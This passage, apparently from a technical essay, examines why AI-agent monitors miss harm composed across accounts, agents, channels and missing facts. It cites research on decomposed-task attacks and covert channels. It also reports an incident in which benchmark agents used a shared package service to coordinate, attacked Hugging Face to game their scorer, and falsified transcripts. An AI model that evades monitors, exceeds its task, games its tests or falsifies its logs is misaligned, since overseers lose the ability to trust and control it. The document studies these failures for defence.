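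They then consider an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power. It has the full history of requests, the exact groups the service can establish, and precise information about what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. It lacks only information about who combines the answers. How well it can do against an attacker with a single attempt depends on whether honest users keep returning through accounts that the service recognises. If they do, an attacker's new accounts stand out, and the monitor can block them while blocking few honest users. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the monitor has to treat them and the attacker alike.

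Sun and colleagues prove that, even in the favourable case, for any fixed low rate of false blocks, an attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

Sun and colleagues tested ten monitors on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Each monitor could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the monitors stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second. The researchers had chosen tasks made up entirely of pieces that honest users also ask for, so a harmful task with one rare and telling piece should be easier to stop.

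Better evidence about identity would help. A company can get it for its own staff fairly easily by giving each person one account, closing the old ones and no longer sharing the reception password. A public AI service would have to ask millions of strangers to prove who they are. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce both access and privacy. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons not to attach their name to a medical or legal question. A service could charge for new accounts or impose a waiting period, which makes attacks harder but also puts off honest newcomers.

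Linking accounts by indirect signs, such as a shared internet address, avoids asking users for documents but creates false links. The four employees who each looked up ten customers probably share an address, so a monitor that merged their accounts would count 40 records and block all four employees. A single account can also contain two people's activity. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes an attacker who used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that judged the key by its history would have judged the victim and the attacker together.

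No provider can link accounts it doesn't run. When Anthropic investigated GTG-1002, it banned accounts as it identified them, but it could see only how its own models were used.

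## Several agents whose separate logs look harmless

A company that runs all its own agents can still miss harm that they do together, even though it doesn't have to guess which accounts belong to one person. Suppose the company replaces the office assistant with a records agent that can read the customer folder but has no email tool, and a mail agent that can email anyone but can't open the folder. Both use a shared cache, which stores recent results so that one agent doesn't have to repeat the other's work.

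A manager asks the records agent which three customers pay the most, and the agent puts its answer in the cache. An hour later, a colleague asks the mail agent to send an outside consultant some figures on large customers. The mail agent finds the answer in the cache and sends it.

| Agent | Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 0 | read file | customer folder, renewals list | 40 rows |
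| Records | 1 | write to cache | three company names and what each pays | done |
| Mail | 0 | read from cache | "largest customers" | three names, three sums |
| Mail | 1 | send email | outside consultant; the names and sums | sent |

The records agent's log shows an ordinary internal summary. As with the note emailed on Tuesday, the mail agent's log would be the same if the figures had come from a public list. The leak is visible only when someone compares the two logs.

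Joint harm occurs when a history is harmful but each agent's own log also fits some harmless history, which can differ between agents. Agent $i$'s log is a partial view $f_i(h)$ of the history $h$, and the harm is a property of $h$.

### When separate monitors are enough

Let $K$ be the set of harmless histories. One monitor per agent, with no contact between them, can be a complete check only if there is a set $G_i$ of acceptable logs for each agent such that

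$$h \in K \iff f_1(h) \in G_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } f_n(h) \in G_n$$

The policy must split into separate conditions, one on each agent's own log. For example, "The records agent never opens the payroll, and the mail agent never writes to journalists" splits this way. Control theorists call this property decomposability.

The office policy can't be expressed as a pair of separate conditions, one on each agent's log. On one harmless morning, the records agent caches its summary and nobody emails anything, so the records agent's log must be acceptable. On another, a colleague caches the same names and sums from the public list and the mail agent sends them to the consultant, so the mail agent's log must be acceptable too. The leak produces exactly these two logs, so both monitors would allow it. The company could forbid the records agent to use the cache at all, but that would also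 stop colleagues inside the company from reusing its summaries.

*On Conditional Decomposability*, a 2012 control theory paper, calls the requirement too restrictive and studies a weaker one, in which the local monitors also observe some shared events. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) notes that any policy can be split among local monitors if the shared events are chosen suitably. In the office, the cache would only need to report the source of each entry to the mail agent's monitor, which could then block emails to outside recipients that contain anything from the records agent.

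If nobody knows in advance which events matter, the company can pool all the logs. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a small abstract example where this is necessary. An office version would have one log for approvals and another for payments, with a separate approval required for each payment. If there are one approval and two payments, each log looks normal by itself, and only someone with both can tell that a payment lacks an approval.

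Pooling the agents' logs fails when a harmful history and a harmless one would give each agent the same log. Tripakis and Rudie cite a proof that no procedure can decide, for every system and policy, whether such a pair of histories exists. The answer may be easy to find for a particular office.

### Secrets split between agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested what language models do when each has only a piece of a secret. In their 119 scenarios, a questioner queries several agents, each with its own table of data. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. The combined answers could reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. Other scenarios require combining answers in the same way but lead to a harmless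 conclusion, so agents that refuse every query don't score well.

For each model and defence, the table gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed and then the share of harmless scenarios in which it succeeded.

| What the agents use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
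| Also several votes by the same agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Also pooled histories and a vote among agents | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With only its own data, GPT-5 stopped sensitive questions at a rate 34 percentage points higher than harmless ones, so the partial views did contain clues for telling the two apart. Qwen and Gemini had the same information but failed to use those clues. Each stopped both kinds of question at exactly the same rate, 31.1% for one model and 34.1% for the other.

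Pooling the histories raised the gap to between 54 and 60 points for all three models. I doubt the pooled information explains most of the increase. A single agent that voted several times, and refused if any vote was against answering, reached 46 to 55 points without the other agents' histories. GPT-5 reached 56 points with just the list and past queries. Patil and colleagues also gave the questioner a correct plan of what to ask, so the questioner's success rates are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

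*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Monitors that read one agent's piece at a time did no better than chance when every piece looked ordinary. Detection recovered when a monitor could see how the pieces fitted together.

Many leaks between agents are simpler than this. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs and counted 311 first-time disclosures of protected values, of which 188 came between the first and third turns. It found no evidence of sustained accumulation over longer runs. Turns that requested confirmation led to a disclosure 26% of the time, compared with less than 3% for any other kind of turn. When an agent confirms a secret value, the disclosure appears in its own log, where its monitor can find it.

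A single agent can also leak information piece by piece. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) found that research agents often revealed company information through their web searches, which can give away more together than separately. Each agent's log contains all its searches, so the monitor has to recognise the pattern but doesn't need anyone else's records.

### Putting the logs in order

Suppose the company makes an exception and lets the consultant receive customer figures until a manager withdraws permission. The access system logs the withdrawal at 10:00:03, and the mail agent logs an email to the consultant at 10:00:01. If the two clocks can differ by up to five seconds, the email may have gone out before or after the withdrawal. Sorting the merged log by time would put the email first and make it look permitted.

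Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out what can be known about order without accurate clocks. One event "happened before" another if any of these holds:

1. Both occurred in the same program, and that program did one before the other.
2. One is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

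If neither event happened before the other in this sense, they are concurrent, and their order can't be determined from the recorded messages. The withdrawal and the email are concurrent unless the access system and the mail agent exchanged messages in between.

Lamport's method for building a single list of events gives each program a counter. The program raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A program that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If one event could have influenced another through steps the system records, it always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't show that an event could have influenced a later one, because concurrent events also get numbers and a fixed rule breaks ties. A log merged this way looks like a complete sequence, but part of its order is arbitrary.

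The list can be wrong when one event influences another through a channel outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may list the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. In the office, a manager could withdraw the consultant's permission and then phone a colleague, who asks the mail agent to send the figures anyway.

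The people on the phone could pass along the first request's number, so that the second gets a higher one. The other remedy is good physical clocks. Lamport shows that clocks prevent this error if

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\kappa} \le \mu$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between two clocks, $\kappa$ is the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs, and $\mu$ is less than the shortest time in which one event can influence another elsewhere. For ordinary quartz clocks, $\kappa$ is about one in a million, so in practice the clocks must agree to within $\mu$. A phone call takes several seconds, so clocks that agree to within one second would be enough. Two programs that exchange messages in a millisecond need clocks about a thousand times better. For unrelated events, such as the email and the withdrawal, the clocks settle the order only if the recorded times differ by more than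 $\epsilon$.

When the order of events across logs is unknown, the same logs can support several verdicts. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) therefore returns every verdict that a possible order produces. Checking every order quickly becomes slow, since two logs of ten entries each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways if nothing fixes the order of entries between them. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) saves time by treating many orders together, but it includes some that could not have occurred.

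### Channels that nobody designed as channels

Merging the logs works only if they cover every route by which one agent can affect another. The company knows about the cache and can log it, but may not have thought of the printer queue or the error that appears when another program is using a file.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program on private data so that it cannot pass information to anyone except the person who called it. He sorted leaks into three groups. Storage includes any file or setting that the program can change and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels exist for another purpose but can carry extra information, like the bill for the program's services. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, like the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

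Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical because a useful program has to call other programs. He instead required every program that a confined program calls to be either trustworthy or confined too. A confined program must also keep no information between calls, which rules out agents with long-term memory. Lampson argued that an operating system could be made trustworthy if its designers listed and blocked every channel, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

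Limiting how much a channel can carry is easier than closing it. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. At 100 characters a row, the renewals list is about 32,000 bits, so leaking it at 30 bits a month would take nearly 90 years. But the first bill could reveal whether one customer plans to cancel, because that takes only one bit.

### The Hugging Face incident

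In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents installed software through a shared package service that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

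Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the benchmark's automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can find a channel nobody intended, but weaker evidence about joint harm, because many of the separate logs did not look harmless. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a monitor reading a single transcript could have flagged that. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so it neither supports nor contradicts this claim. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's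 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

To reconstruct the joint history, the investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that their roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of most transcripts were missing, so they had a bit over 90% of that activity. Agents had also communicated elsewhere, including outside the package service, but the investigators believe this was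 a small minority of the traffic.

METR lists further limits. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The team had six days on site and far too much text to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the team couldn't rule out that these agents had misled it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

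### Logs within an agent's reach

Roughly 7% of the transcripts were partly false. In at least 96, some recorded tool calls didn't match what the computer had run. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts, and the investigators saw no reasoning about deceiving people. Skilful falsification would be harder to find, so 7% is best read as a minimum. But the investigators argue that large-scale tampering would probably have left some intermediate cases, and they found none.

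This weakens the assumption, shared by every check discussed so far, that the recording method $f$ stays the same whatever the agent does. An agent that can influence $f$ can make a harmful history produce the same log as a harmless one. Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was false from the start.

A log is therefore better evidence when the agent can't affect its storage or the software that writes it. A record kept by the operating system's kernel is harder for the agent to alter than one kept by the agent's own software, but an agent that takes over the whole machine could falsify both. In the office, the mail server runs on a separate machine and keeps its own list of outgoing messages. Comparing that list with the mail agent's log would expose an email that the log omits, unless the agent had gained control of the mail server too.

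## Harm that depends on facts no log records

A monitor can miss a leak even when the log covers every agent and program in the office and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a regional manager asks the office assistant to send the renewals list to the account-planning mailing list. The assistant reads the customer folder, which sets the monitor's flag, and emails the 40 rows to the mailing list's address, which is in the company's own domain. The monitor blocks only outside addresses, so it allows the email. But one of the mailing list's 14 members is an outside consultant who joined for a project last spring and was not removed when it ended.

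The log correctly shows which records the assistant sent and to which address, but not who reads mail at that address. The log would have been the same if the records had stayed inside the company.

Even when the reader is an outsider, the harm can depend on further facts. The customers may have consented to this consultant seeing their data. Some of the rows may belong to the consultant's own firm, which is itself a customer. The consultant may want the list to plan renewals or for a competitor, and may already know most of what is in it. The one-line office policy accounts for none of this. Rules on health records and similar data have many exceptions that depend on such facts, so they can permit an email in one case and forbid the same email in another.

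| Question about the email | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the mailing list have an outside member? | The mail server |
| Has the customer consented to sharing? | The contract register, if the company keeps one |
| Does this use fit the purpose the customer agreed to? | A person who knows the contract and the project |
| What does the consultant already know about these customers? | Only the consultant |

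A monitor could look up membership and consent. Deciding whether a purpose is allowed takes human judgement, because a contract might permit sharing "to improve the service" without specifying whether that includes renewal planning. Nobody at the company can establish what the consultant already knows, because the company could ask but couldn't check the answer.

### True, false or unknown

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, built these gaps into the definition of a log. Their log gives each basic statement, such as "Bob is Alice's doctor", one of three values: true, false or unknown. They list four reasons why a statement can be unknown:

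- It is subjective, so a machine can't decide it. An example is whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious.
- It concerns the future, such as whether a reply will arrive within 30 days.
- Another system holds the information. The mailing list's membership is unknown in this sense, because it is on the mail server.
- The log has gaps in the past, so some relevant moments may be missing from it altogether.

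As the log grows, an unknown statement can become true or false, but a true or false statement never changes. The method can therefore check a policy in stages, each time resolving what the current log can decide and returning a residual policy with only the conditions still open. Garg and colleagues prove that each stage finishes and that the residual policy is equivalent to the original, however the log grows afterwards.

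Suppose the company relaxes its rule. A customer's record may now go to a person only if that person is an employee, or if the customer has consented and the email fits the agreed purpose:

$$\text{employee} \lor (\text{consent} \land \text{purpose})$$

With the assistant's log alone, all three conditions are unknown for the people behind the address, so the whole rule remains undecided. The mail server and the staff directory then show that 13 of the 14 members are employees, which settles the rule for them. The consultant is not an employee, so the residual policy is "consent and purpose". Suppose the contract register shows that 37 of the 40 customers consented. For those 37, only the purpose is still unknown, and a manager can probably judge it for all of them at once. For the other three, the method reports a violation without anyone having to judge the purpose, because it could not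 change the verdict.

Garg and colleagues give a longer example in which a patient, Alice, asks for her medical record on day 3. The records department must reply as soon as is feasible and within 30 days. On day 11, someone there sends her a message. The method finds the request, the reply and the sender's role automatically. An auditor must decide whether the message contained her record, and whether a reply was feasible on day 3 or day 7, the other days in the log.

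An auditor can take a week over such questions, but a live monitor has to allow or block the email while the purpose is still unknown, and the method doesn't specify which. Garg and colleagues designed the method for audits after the fact. They show that it can also run live if the policy contains no subjective conditions or future duties and the monitor receives every relevant past log. Without every log, the monitor can't treat a missing consent as proof that the customer did not consent. If some contracts are still in a filing cabinet and not in the register, the consent may turn up later, and a report of a violation would be premature.

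#### The estimate for health privacy

Garg and colleagues estimated how much of a real law this method could check. They used the 84 clauses about transmitting health information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health data. Written in logic, the clauses contain 881 basic conditions, of which 578 are subjective. The researchers judged that a modest design effort, such as standardising message formats, would let a machine check 402 of the 578, leaving 176 for people to check.

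On that assumption, a machine could check every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses. It could check at least 80% of the conditions in 24 more and at least half in another 29. It could check none in six clauses, though five of these contain only one condition.

This would reduce auditors' work a good deal, but it is less useful for automatic blocking. The percentages count conditions, and a clause with four of its five conditions settled can still depend entirely on the fifth. Only the 17 clauses, one in five, are sure to get a verdict without a person. Garg and colleagues also had no data on how often each clause applies, so the 17 could cover most transmissions or hardly any.

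The standard formats also depend on the sender to label information correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the sender tags each message with whose information it carries, and the machine reads the tag to check the condition. The authors acknowledge that a tag may not match the content. When it doesn't, the check can give the wrong result.

### Recorded runs with no approvals

In October 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues published *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which examined whether existing recordings of agents contain the facts needed to check policies. They replayed the recordings through MonPoly, an established monitor whose rules can refer to earlier events, particular people or objects, and elapsed time. The recordings included 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and 483 attacks from STAC, each ending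 in a harmful step. Because no agent ran during the study, it measured when a rule would have raised an alarm, not what an agent would have done after being blocked.

| Policy | Fact it needs | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions of five types need an earlier approval | The approval | Almost never |
| Payments may go only to payees in earlier account records | The payee and those records | Yes, in banking tasks |
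| Emails may go only to people in directory entries seen earlier | The recipient and those entries | Yes, in office tasks |
| Data may leave only within 24 hours of consent | The time of each event | Never |

The five types of risky action are irreversible changes (such as deletions), removal of protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to settings or devices. Together, the five approval rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC cases as MonPoly, so the software was applying the rules as written.

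None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule against payment without approval flags every payment. A list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. In banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is a normal part of those tasks.

Better recording would not have helped here, because there was almost no approval to record. AgentDojo users write one message at the start and get no further turns. In STAC, users do reply, but only three of the 483 cases contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before a change. Agents can therefore produce usable records of approval if someone is available to give it, and many real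 offices could arrange that.

The rules about payees and recipients did better because they used facts that the recordings contained. In banking, adding the payee's history to the payment rule cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%, so the gap between the two rates grew by about 11 percentage points. For the email rule, false alarms fell from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%, so the gap grew by only one point. These false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs.

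These rules also need a trustworthy source for each fact. The first versions accepted some text as proof that a payee or recipient was known, even though an outsider could have written it. Later versions accepted a name only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. This fixed the problem in the cases tested, with no change in detection or false alarms.

The researchers could not test timed rules on the recordings, which had no clock times, so they wrote their own logs. On these logs, MonPoly allowed or flagged the same export depending only on the age of the consent. This shows that the language can express the rule, but it doesn't show how well the rule would work in an office.

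Other harms depended on what a text meant. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the STAC cases in this group. Such harms are also common in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, where the approval rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, barely better than chance.

They propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, including its time, the recipient, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. For the office email, the state before the call could include the mailing list's membership if someone thought to record it. No field covers the purpose of the email or what its readers already know.

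### What the asker already knows

Suppose the assistant also answers questions about pay, and the company lets managers see team totals but not individual salaries. A manager asks for the total pay of a five-person team and gets 400,000. The manager then asks for the total of four of the five and gets 310,000. Subtracting gives the fifth person's salary:

$$400{,}000 - 310{,}000 = 90{,}000$$

Each answer is a permitted total, so this is composed harm, and a sequence-level check can stop it. One such check, called query auditing, uses a record of the first question to detect that the second answer would isolate one person, and can then refuse it. For totals like these, the check requires only a list of who is in each group, and the same arithmetic works for a long series of overlapping groups.

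Suppose another manager already knows the other four salaries, perhaps because the four colleagues mentioned them over lunch. This manager asks only for the team total, gets 400,000, subtracts the four salaries' sum of 310,000, and learns the same salary. The log contains one permitted question and one permitted answer. It would be identical if the manager knew none of the salaries and needed the total for a budget. A longer memory doesn't help the auditor, because the manager asked only one question.

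Even if the manager knows only that each of the four earns between 75,000 and 80,000, the manager can infer that the fifth earns between 80,000 and 100,000. Restricting answers to larger teams makes it less likely that anybody knows all the other salaries, but somebody who knows 499 of 500 salaries can still work out the last one.

#### Dwork's theorem

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard against every kind of outside knowledge. In her example, a person's exact height is a secret, and the database gives the average height of women by nationality. Knowing that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman reveals little by itself, but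 combined with the database's average it gives her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The theorem has three main premises:

1. The answers are useful. They tell the asker things that the asker could not have predicted, and they remain hard to predict even for somebody who knows the secret. There must be enough of this unpredictability to hide a secret of the relevant length.
2. The data contain such a secret.
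3. Without outside knowledge, the secret is hard to discover, even for somebody with access to the answers.

Under these conditions, some piece of outside knowledge is almost useless by itself but reveals the secret when combined with the answers. The proof constructs it. Let $y$ be the secret, written as a string of bits, and let $r$ be a random-looking string of the same length that anyone with the answers can compute. The outside knowledge is

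$$z = y \oplus r$$

together with the recipe for computing $r$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that each bit of $y$ stays the same where $r$ has a 0 and flips where $r$ has a 1. To somebody without the answers, $z$ looks random. Somebody with the answers computes $r$, flips the same bits back and has the secret.

The salary example works the same way, with subtraction in place of flipping bits. The outside knowledge is the sum of the other four salaries, 310,000. Someone who knows only that sum learns nothing about the fifth salary unless the five are related, but can calculate it exactly once they also have the total.

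Dwork also shows how much the answers add. The chance of finding the secret with both the outside knowledge and the answers exceeds the chance with the outside knowledge alone by at least

$$1 - (\gamma + \mu + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\gamma$ bounds the chance that the construction finds no suitable secret in the data, $\mu$ is the chance of discovering one without outside knowledge, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far $r$ is from truly random. All three can be small, so the difference can be close to 1. A more general version of the proof covers answers that are only approximately correct.

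Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, point out that the theorem shows the existence of only one "arguably contrived" adversary, whose outside knowledge fits the database perfectly. It doesn't show that such adversaries are common. The adversary in the office is realistic, though, because colleagues do tell each other what they earn.

*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) argues that releasing a fact about a whole population need not count as a breach. On this view, the database didn't breach Terry Gross's privacy, because anyone who knew how women's heights are distributed could have predicted her height without it. This is reasonable for national averages, but it doesn't cover the payroll, because knowing how salaries are distributed across the country doesn't reveal what five particular people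 earn in total.

Dwork's own response was to change the policy. Differential privacy requires that any given answer be almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. If $x$ and $x'$ are two databases that differ by one person, and $K$ is the program that answers questions, then for every set of answers $S$

$$\Pr[K(x) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[K(x') \in S]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection. The requirement concerns only the program that gives the answers, so the company can enforce it without knowing anything about the asker. It ensures that including one person's data makes little difference to the risk that someone works out a secret, but it doesn't eliminate that risk. A precise national average could still reveal Terry Gross's height.

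For small teams, this protection removes most of the answer's value. A common method is to add random noise to each total. If salaries can be as high as 200,000 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the noise averages about 200,000 in size. That is half of a 400,000 total, but only 0.05% of a 400 million payroll at a company of 5,000 people. The manager who needs a budget for five people would have to do without the assistant's answer or get an exception.

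### Looking facts up

The obvious remedy for the mailing list is to have the monitor look up its members on the mail server before allowing the email. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, propose this on a larger scale. They study user-requested actions that look appropriate but break a company rule because of a fact the agent can't see. Their test set, PhantomPolicy, covers eight categories of such violations. Its tools return ordinary business data with no note of which rules apply, and it includes matching safe cases, so a monitor can't do well by blocking everything.

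Their checker, Sentinel, keeps a map of the company's people, data and permissions. It works out how each action would change the map, tests the result against the company's rules, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. For the office email, the map would show customer records reaching a person outside the company. Unlike Setia and colleagues' world judge, Sentinel checks each action before it happens.

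Wu and Gong present Sentinel to show what is possible under favourable conditions, where the checker has the relevant facts. In an office, somebody has to keep those facts current. If the consultant has an address in the company's domain and the staff directory lists everyone with such an address as an employee, the lookup will wrongly identify the consultant as an employee. As with the scheduled mailing, the mail server should also do the check when it sends the message.

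Lookups are still the easiest improvement to make, and they would probably be enough for the mailing list. They can't supply the purpose of an email unless somebody has already judged and recorded it, and they can't answer the payroll question because there is nothing to look up.

### Asking a person

A person can judge whether renewal planning fits the purpose the customers agreed to. Garg and colleagues' method helps by reducing the request to the conditions still open. An approver who is asked "Does this use fit the contract?" can give a better answer than one who is given the whole log and asked to approve the request.

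But the person needs the right facts. If the monitor asks the regional manager to confirm an email to the account-planning list, the manager will probably say yes, having forgotten, like everyone else, that the consultant is on the list. The log will then contain an approval that meets the rule but doesn't make the email any safer. The monitor should look up the list's members first so that it can name the outside member in its request.

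It also matters whom the monitor asks. A manager can approve a use of the data but can't consent on a customer's behalf, and getting an answer from 40 customers could take weeks. In the payroll case, only the manager asking for the total knows whether it will reveal a salary. An honest manager might say that it will, but one who wants the salary has a strong reason to say it won't, and the monitor can't tell from the answer which kind of manager it is dealing with.

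### Writing the assumption into the rule

Designers of complex machines often divide a requirement into an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee about the machine. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, published in September 2026, apply this to agents. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If $A$ is the assumption and $G$ the guarantee, a run complies when

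$$A \Rightarrow G$$

Their software, ContrAgent, checks the two parts separately. If the assumption has permanently failed, ContrAgent reports a problem with the environment. If the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not, it reports a violation by the agent. Otherwise the contract stays active. During a live run, ContrAgent acts on either kind of failure. Depending on the contract, it can block a call, suggest a safer one or refer the decision to a person.

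For the office, the company could write:

- **Assumption:** everyone on an internal mailing list is an employee.
- **Guarantee:** the assistant sends customer records only to internal addresses.

On the day of the leak, the assumption is false but the guarantee holds, so the assistant has complied with its contract even though the consultant has received the customer records. If ContrAgent can read the list's membership, it detects the false assumption and blocks the email. Otherwise, the assumption is recorded but not checked, and the leak still happens.

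The sentence still has some value. The company can see from it which fact the monitor relies on and have somebody check the mailing lists every month. After a leak, investigators also know to examine the membership list instead of the assistant. The office monitor relied on the same assumption from the start, but nobody had written it down.

ContrAgent performed well where the log contained the necessary facts. On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, an unprotected agent completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures allowed and correctly refused 32% of those they forbade. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and refused 98%. A second language model acting as judge also led the agent to refuse 98% of the forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much that the agent completed only 24% of the allowed ones. The conditions that decided these tasks were mostly ones that a program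 can read directly from the log, such as whether the agent had called a certain tool and whether the call had succeeded.

On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues left out the rules that need facts from the benchmark's database and used 37 that they could decide from tool names, arguments and order. Their results are therefore good evidence for precise rules about logged events, and they don't test how the method copes with missing facts. (Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.)

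The payroll contract would have to include the assumption that no manager who asks for a team's salary total knows all but one of the salaries in it. No program can test that assumption, but a payroll officer who reads it can judge how plausible it is for a close-knit team of five, and may decide that the assistant shouldn't answer questions about teams that small.

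## When a complete check of sequences can exist

Some rules for the office assistant can be checked completely. Suppose the assistant may not send outside email after a manager withdraws permission. All its email goes through the company's mail server, which also receives the withdrawal. A monitor on that server only has to record whether the withdrawal has arrived and block outside email once it has. It will block every forbidden email and no permitted one, however capable the assistant is and whatever it is trying to do.

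Four conditions make this possible:

1. The monitor receives every event that matters to the rule before the event takes effect.
2. The monitor can stop the event that would complete a violation.
3. The rule is a safety property of the events that the monitor receives, so every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it.
4. An algorithm can decide whether any given finite sequence of events breaks the rule.

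### Why these conditions are enough

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study monitors that receive each action before a program performs it and can always stop the program. A policy in their model is a set of forbidden finite sequences, called Bad, and every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. The model therefore builds in everything on the list except the algorithm, and their theorem is

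$$\text{a complete monitor exists} \iff \text{an algorithm can decide whether a sequence is in Bad}$$

(They call a complete monitor "exact" and a transparent one "permissive".)

Suppose the algorithm exists. Before each action, the monitor adds the action to the sequence so far, runs the algorithm, and stops the program if the longer sequence is forbidden. This catches every violation at the step where it would occur. It never interrupts a permitted sequence, because any sequence with a forbidden beginning is itself forbidden.

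If a complete monitor exists, it can serve as the algorithm for deciding whether a sequence is forbidden. The algorithm feeds the sequence to the monitor one action at a time. The sequence is forbidden if the monitor stops any action, and permitted otherwise.

If no such algorithm exists, every sound monitor cuts short infinitely many permitted sequences, and every transparent monitor lets infinitely many forbidden ones through. If either monitor made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them all with a list of exceptions and get a complete monitor, which is impossible without such an algorithm.

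### Predicting an act and stopping it

The company might read the month-end script before running it to work out whether it leaks anything. This is often easy for a particular script, but no checker can do it for every script. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will finish or run forever.

Take any program $M$. Write a script that first runs $M$ without touching any file or connection and then, if $M$ finishes, emails the customer list to an outsider. Then

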